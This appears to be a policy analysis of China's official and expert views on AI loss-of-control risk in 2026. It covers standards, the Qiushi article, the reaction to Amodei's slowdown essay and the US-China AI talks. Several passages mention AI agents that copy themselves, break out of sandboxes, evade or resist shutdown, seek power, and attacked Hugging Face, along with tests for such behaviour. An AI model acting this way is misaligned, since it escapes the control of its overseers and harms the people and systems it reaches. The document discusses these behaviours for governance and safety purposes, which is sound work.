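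Some Chinese readers take the journal's term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The word 爆发 can describe a volcano, an epidemic or a sudden surge, so it need not mean AI systems that improve themselves at an accelerating rate. The sentence about human survival doesn't depend on this translation, though. More importantly, Thibodeau cautions that people may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article did not call for slower development. *Qiushi* regularly prints Xi's speeches, and officials read it for guidance, so its editors probably did not publish such a warning carelessly. Their decision shows that it is now acceptable for an official to discuss extinction, but not that the Politburo has adopted the view.

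### Think tanks and the security ministry

Other parts of the state give loss of control a much lower priority. The think tank CAICT ranked it medium-to-low in late 2025. This was a judgement about timing, made before the incidents of summer 2026, and CAICT could revise it. An organisation with limited staff may reasonably deal first with hackers who are already active.

But the ranking matches a change in CAICT's own tests. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model wanted power or was hostile to humanity. Its published results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. This narrowing matters because Ding looked at three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT updated its benchmark regularly. CAICT may still run the other tests privately. But hallucinations are what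 ordinary customers complain about, and all fifteen models in the results that the 2025 report cites had a hallucination rate above 10%.

The security services worry more about people using AI than about AI acting on its own. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026, when American executives were calling for slower development and newspapers were full of talk about extinction. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) points out that Chen did not mention extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, followed by cyber threats. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) presented the essay as a warning about the Party's hold on power.

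Outlook India reports that Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious dangers to China's critical infrastructure. He feared these models because foreigners had them. That fear can lead to better defences or, just as easily, to demand for Chinese models that are equally good at hacking.

Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with links to the intelligence services, has similar views. In November he wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, that institutions lag behind technology. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he asked for faster legislation on AI, data and biotechnology, and told officials to prepare for the worst case. The dangers he described were mainly deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms. He also proposed a national AI network that would combine data from different government bodies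 and spot threats in real time.

Fu's article came out about ten days after the one in *Qiushi*. Both appeared in authoritative Party publications but described the danger differently, which suggests that the Party had not settled on one account. This also helps explain why foreign observers disagree so much about China's position. Readers of TC260 and *Qiushi* see officials preparing for AI that escapes human control, while readers of Chen and Fu see a government guarding itself against rumours and spies.

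### What the texts require

Most of these documents put no duty on anyone outside government. The table sets out the main ones that deal with control of AI.

| Date | Document | What it covers | Practical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee | Keeping AI under human control | Advice |
| September 2024 | TC260 framework, version 1.0 | AI that gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | Voluntary |
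| April 2025 | Account of the Politburo session | Monitoring, warning and emergency response | General instruction to officials |
| May 2026 | Joint policy on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" | Duties for developers |
| In draft, September 2026 | National standard for agent safety | Safety of AI agents | Compulsory once in force |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | AI goals that threaten human survival | None |

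The agent policy is the first of these with practical instructions for companies. Developers have to get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening, blocking it and repairing the damage. They should also protect agents against poisoned training data and tampering with algorithms. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own, and should keep the final say.

These demands are sensible, and some would help with more dangerous systems too. For example, a company that has built a way to stop a misbehaving shopping agent has a start on stopping a more dangerous one. But the duty to improve an ability is hard to enforce unless somebody defines how good the ability must be, which the compulsory standard could do. Brian Tse of Concordia told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

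A voluntary standard can have force in China. The standard listing 31 risks for chatbots is formally voluntary, but the Cyberspace Administration uses it when deciding which chatbots to approve, so a company that ignored it would be unable to sell its chatbot. The regulator could treat parts of the TC260 framework the same way, by asking for evidence that a model does not copy itself or evade its operators. It would then need testers who could check that evidence, which is harder than checking political content.

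A general AI law would be the most direct way to create legal duties. The State Council put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI. The same article of the amendment also commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure.

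Unlike Anthropic, China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. This could work well if testers see models early enough, but it is still unclear whether a state laboratory can insist on seeing them.

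### Concern and the priority on growth

One reading is that official concern is growing. The risk appeared in the work of an ethics committee, then in a standards framework, and then in a joint policy by three powerful agencies and a draft compulsory standard. Officials have also become more specific, moving from the vague term "controllable" in 2018 to Wang's description of models breaking out of a sandbox, which has a precise technical meaning.

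On the other reading, these statements commit the government to little. None of the documents in the table directs a company to stop training a more capable model. The government can warn about extinction in a journal, endorse a network of professors and carry on as before. It spends its money and political effort on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices under a programme called AI Plus.

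*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces the priority on growth in China's approach to AI to a long history of treating science as a means of development and state-building. It opens with a Beijing subway station that got a mural of gunpowder, printing, papermaking and the compass in 1984, early in the country's economic reforms. Leaders brought up on that history credit new technology with making a poor country strong.

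In her introduction to a translation of *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS says she thinks China's leaders favour a pragmatic approach centred on adoption, in contrast to the American pursuit of superintelligence. But she also sees in Xi a nearly messianic belief that AI can fix the country's problems. Di worries about unemployment and social conflict, but still wants the state to use subsidies and diplomacy to spread Chinese AI abroad.

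Officials often deny that AI safety and development conflict. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. The comparison is fair for most products, since customers will not buy an agent that damages their files. But it fails for a system that nobody knows how to control, because development would have to stop until someone found a way to control it.

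Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong, after American executives had called for a slowdown, that development was the main thing and that worries alone did not justify restrictions. He made an exception for systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, TASS reported, citing the *South China Morning Post*. The exception covers much of what people mean by loss of control, so Gao has not abandoned the argument of his 2021 paper. But a regulator who followed his advice would need to recognise such a system before it was dangerous, and interpretability researchers cannot yet do that reliably.

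Some Chinese executives doubt that their models are advanced enough to face the kind of risk that Americans are debating. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether they were, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up, Thorbecke reported in October. If officials think the same, they give loss of control low priority because they believe Chinese AI is not yet advanced enough for it to be a risk. Their concern should then rise as Chinese models improve, though by then there may be little time to prepare.

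An opinion article in the *New York Times* on 23 November predicted a sharper turn, in which China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed this as fiction and cited AI Plus as proof of steady support for innovation, as a newspaper owned by the Party would be expected to. Regulators did slow companies down in 2023, when some chatbots waited months for approval, but that was over political content, which officials already feared. They would probably react in a similar way to the risk of losing control of AI only after an accident inside China.

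The evidence best supports a limited version of the first reading. Concern has grown among scientists with access to the leadership and among the officials who regulate AI, and it has begun to affect rules for AI agents. Lao Mein's claim that official documents show no concern about extinction is no longer true. But Lao Mein was right to doubt that such documents show a willingness to limit AI, because no Chinese leader has offered to give up a more capable model for safety.

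The agent standard is the next thing to watch, because a strict version would delay products that AI Plus is meant to spread. Regulators could require companies to test whether an agent copies itself or resists shutdown, and refuse approval to any agent that fails. Companies would lose money, and officials would have to defend the delay to colleagues with growth targets. A standard that requires only activity logs and warnings to users would be much easier to agree on but do little about the danger that *Qiushi* described.

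## Why American warnings about superintelligence are distrusted

The loudest warnings about AI's dangers come from American executives, which also makes things harder for Chinese officials who want strict rules for AI agents. The executive who has warned most forcefully also wants China to stay behind in AI. Many people in China conclude that the warnings are a tactic. The facts they cite are mostly accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

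### The argument from motive

American AI companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Some also support limits on chip exports to China, refuse Chinese customers, and propose a slowdown that would leave them ahead. They would gain if everyone believed the warning, so a suspicious listener infers that they give it to protect their lead.

Anthropic fits this description best. Early in 2025 DeepSeek came close to the best American models at a lower cost, which made some people doubt that the limits on chip exports were working. Dario Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the limits now mattered even more. In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic asked Washington to close loopholes in the limits. It thought America could stretch a lead of several months to between one and two years. The limits matter because China is well behind only in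 computing power, not in energy or talent, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf.

Anthropic also bars users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

A person who sincerely feared both runaway AI and a Chinese lead might also want to combine chip limits on China with an American slowdown. If American companies were eight months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies carried on as before, they would lose six months of progress and their lead would shrink to two months. If they had started two years ahead, they would still be eighteen months ahead. By lengthening the American lead, chip limits would make a slowdown much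 easier for Amodei to accept, whether or not they also make Anthropic richer. To a Chinese developer, this means that China is supposed to fall further behind so that America can slow down without losing its lead.

Americans' motives for warning about superintelligence also don't show whether the danger is real. People can profit from warning about a real danger, as companies that sell smoke alarms do. People with no stake in American companies can test whether AI systems behave in ways that could let them escape human control. Neither the Fudan University professor who studies whether agents copy themselves nor Zeng Yi, who advises slowing down, gains anything from chip limits.

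Timing is another problem for the theory that American companies invented the danger to hold China back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his own work on AI risks to 2016, years before he helped found Anthropic and six years before Washington introduced broad limits on AI chips for China.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned over the danger and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were a sales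 tactic. One employee can't vouch for everyone's sincerity, but Coxon had little to gain by making his former employers look more honest.

Readers still have good reason to check the parts of a message that benefit the speaker, and Americans do this too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger precautions than Amodei does, concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

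### The reaction to Amodei's essay

Amodei published his proposal to slow AI development on 12 September 2026. He made it because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company, and Anthropic agreed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

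In the essay's section on China, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions two more requests, for better protection against theft of models and for measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

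Chinese state media responded to Amodei's essay within a day. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* claimed to have found a "hidden agenda" in the essay and called it a "Cold War playbook". It argued that Amodei wanted to choke off China first, widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said when asked about the essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast.

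*Global Times* had the order of events roughly right. Anthropic argued in its May paper that talks with China on AI safety go best when America has a large lead, so a Chinese negotiator would start from a weak position. The newspaper also accused Amodei of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance, but he had written that a worldwide slowdown would require Chinese cooperation.

Neither *Global Times* nor Guo denied that AI is dangerous. *Global Times* listed the risk of "technological runaway" among the challenges facing all of humanity, but objected to what Amodei wanted to do about it. Beijing rejected the slowdown, and so did President Trump, who said the day after the essay came out that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official who favoured slowing down would have had trouble arguing that America was ready to do the same.

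### Liu Shengyu's post

Distrust of Anthropic goes well beyond state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal essay on WeChat about living with superhuman AI. It spread widely, and ChinaTalk translated parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run efficiently on a chip. He expected AI to match him at this within six months to a year, and was sad about losing a craft he had spent years learning. He kept working because other companies would build the same models even if he stopped.

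Liu thought society might end up close to one of two extremes. One was communism, in which AI frees people from work and everyone lives better. He named the other after *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city under corporate rule, because a few technology companies would keep the best AI for a small elite. He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share the best AI cheaply and openly. He wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent, but says Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

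Comments on Liu's post were overwhelmingly supportive, both on the blog and on sites where Chinese engineers gather. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. The business sites Huxiu and 36Kr covered the post sympathetically, as did the state-owned outlet Yicai. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down. Commenters are rarely typical of their profession, so the comments don't show how many Chinese engineers agree with Liu.

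Liu and Amodei both expect AI to surpass people soon, and both feel stuck in a race. Each is afraid that the other side will control the most powerful system. Liu wants to give everyone the best models, which would prevent a monopoly but do nothing to keep the models themselves under control. He worries more about who will own superhuman AI than about whether anyone will be able to control it, and Amodei's remarks on China gave him a reason to.

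ChinaTalk also explains why people who follow American debates closely can still misread them. A ChinaTalk writer told a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference in Seoul that Amodei believes in liberal democracy and thinks AI will greatly increase national power, so he wants democracies to have the best AI. The attendee was baffled that this was the whole explanation. According to ChinaTalk, political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls to find out what Americans want, and look for a coordinated plan against China. They tend to overlook Americans' sincere beliefs and their disagreements with one another. Chinese engineers used to assume that their American colleagues shared their hopes for technology, and they were furious to learn that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

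### Competition over what counts as the risk

In a *China Daily* article published exactly a year before Liu's post, Dong, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued that warnings about a shared danger had not brought countries together because countries also compete to define the danger. People can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can yet prove whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so each party promotes the risk that suits it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies essential to any solution, Dong argued, while Europe prefers to talk about ethics, where it has experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.

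The essay is fairer than most arguments about motives because it applies the same suspicion to China. Dong also accepts that careful research and safeguards are necessary however people define the risks. Instead of waiting for a single worldwide agreement, Dong would let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

This explains why governments emphasise different risks better than it explains why they fail to cooperate. America and the Soviet Union also had strategic reasons for what they said about nuclear weapons, but they still signed treaties. There is also less uncertainty now than when Dong wrote, because investigators could reconstruct a real attack, the one on Hugging Face. Having governments try competing approaches to regulation would offer little protection if one of them released a system that nobody could stop.

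### Foreign interpretations of China's response

Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. She argues that people who judge Beijing by its dismissive statements miss how much regulation it is already planning. She also thinks open-weight models matter to China's geopolitical position, since about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. A major security incident might change Beijing's mind about releasing them. Given its response to COVID-19, she thinks the government would then probably shut outsiders out rather than share what had happened.

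Schaefer's interpretation fits September's statements well, because the critics attacked Amodei's remedy but mostly did not dispute the danger. But it can't show how much China would give up to reduce the danger, which is what worries American sceptics.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expects Beijing to give up very little. He led policy on AI and China at the White House under President Biden. The Americans sent technical experts to the two governments' only official AI dialogue, in 2024, and by his account the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip limits. He thinks Beijing uses such talks to seek the technology it needs to catch up. He also points to China's distrust of arms control and its lack of an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first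 agreements. He advises Washington to talk only about safety while tightening the chip limits, so that the American lead, which he puts at eight months, grows to eighteen or twenty-four.

The complaints in 2024 are weaker evidence of bad faith than McGuire suggests. Diplomats who sincerely saw the limits as hostile would have complained about them too. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May 2026, another former Biden official, Julian Gewirtz, recalled that Beijing first refused to discuss AI safety partly because of the limits. It agreed later, when it saw little downside. Gewirtz pointed out that Chinese regulators were themselves forbidding companies to buy Nvidia's chips for fear of dependence on America, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing wants talks mainly to obtain chips.

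McGuire's stronger point is that nobody has a reliable way to check from outside whether a country is keeping a promise not to train a certain kind of model, so the other side couldn't be sure that even a sincere promise was being kept. But his plan would confirm the suspicion that *Global Times* voiced in September, because the plan combines talks about a shared danger with an openly declared effort to widen the American lead.

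Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of public opposition to AI in China to "control, not consent". If she is right, Beijing's statements reveal little about what ordinary people would accept, and foreigners who hear no objections to fast development should not assume that everyone supports it. Control does less to explain the anger at Amodei. Editors could have removed Liu's post, but neither the state nor DeepSeek had to make engineers agree with it.

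### The talks of 2026

Distrust has not prevented the American and Chinese governments from agreeing to talk more about AI. After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, when they agreed that people and not AI should control nuclear weapons.

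At their next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump uses the phrase for all AI because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, so the American text does not commit anyone to discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not.

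The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for the American version and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua for the Chinese one. The table shows what each side reported about AI after each meeting.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks aimed at keeping powerful models away from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and a new intergovernmental dialogue |
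| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | People always involved in military decisions by AI | Joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The November accounts differ more than the September ones. McGuire had predicted that the two countries would accept limits on military AI only for nuclear weapons. Only Bessent described a rule covering all major military action, which would go further. Xi's reported words about human control are much vaguer and also cover civilian AI. According to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards, then admitted that they had not gone into definitions.

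The incident channel could be useful sooner. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who will answer the call on each side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

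Washington announced further chip limits days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xi met Trump anyway and promised more cooperation on AI. Beijing was therefore willing to discuss AI risks without first winning relief on chips, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of its motives. But it has promised only to talk and to report incidents, neither of which would slow any Chinese company.

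The experts whom Concordia quoted in May suggest what kinds of cooperation Beijing might accept or refuse. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted China and America to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that America had written alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred to focus on narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk.

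### Raising the subject in China

Jacques Thibodeau titled an essay *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, and September's events support that claim, at least for public warnings from company executives. Amodei's essay warned about both AI and China, and Chinese readers responded to the warning about China. A foreigner who wants to discuss the dangers of AI would do better to keep the two warnings separate.

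Chinese scientists who are respected at home are the best people to take these warnings to officials. Yao and Zeng, for example, can't easily be accused of wanting to protect an American company's lead. Foreigners can help by giving such scientists evidence and letting them judge it, but should not tell them what to say, because a Chinese researcher who seems to repeat foreign lines loses the independence that made people listen. Effective altruists had their own reasons for working quietly through a few well-informed people.

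Independent foreign researchers start with an advantage over the staff of American AI companies, who have to answer for their employer's views on chips. Engineers who have tested dangerous models can offer experience as well as opinions. In May, Matt Sheehan recommended that the United States and China hold working-level talks on testing, partly to improve Chinese companies' tests for severe risks. He acknowledged that learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it, so he suggested sharing only fairly general information about methods, which would still help a Chinese laboratory find problems in its own models.

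Foreigners should also expect questions about export controls and answer them honestly. Someone who hides their support for the controls and is found out will confirm the suspicion of a hidden agenda. It is better to admit the disagreement and ask whether the evidence about AI agents is sound regardless. Many people who worry about AI don't share Amodei's position. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most advocates of a pause want both countries to stop, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also sign. On the EA Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei's position on China. Chinese readers rarely hear about these disputes, which are good evidence against a coordinated American plan.

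Talk of winning a race is especially harmful. When an American announces a huge national project to reach superintelligence first, it gives Chinese officials a reason to start their own, no matter how many safety warnings come with the announcement.

The most persuasive evidence is an experiment that a Chinese laboratory can repeat on a Chinese model. If an agent built on that model also copies itself or evades a shutdown, Chinese researchers can rely on their own result and don't have to trust the Americans who first reported the behavior.
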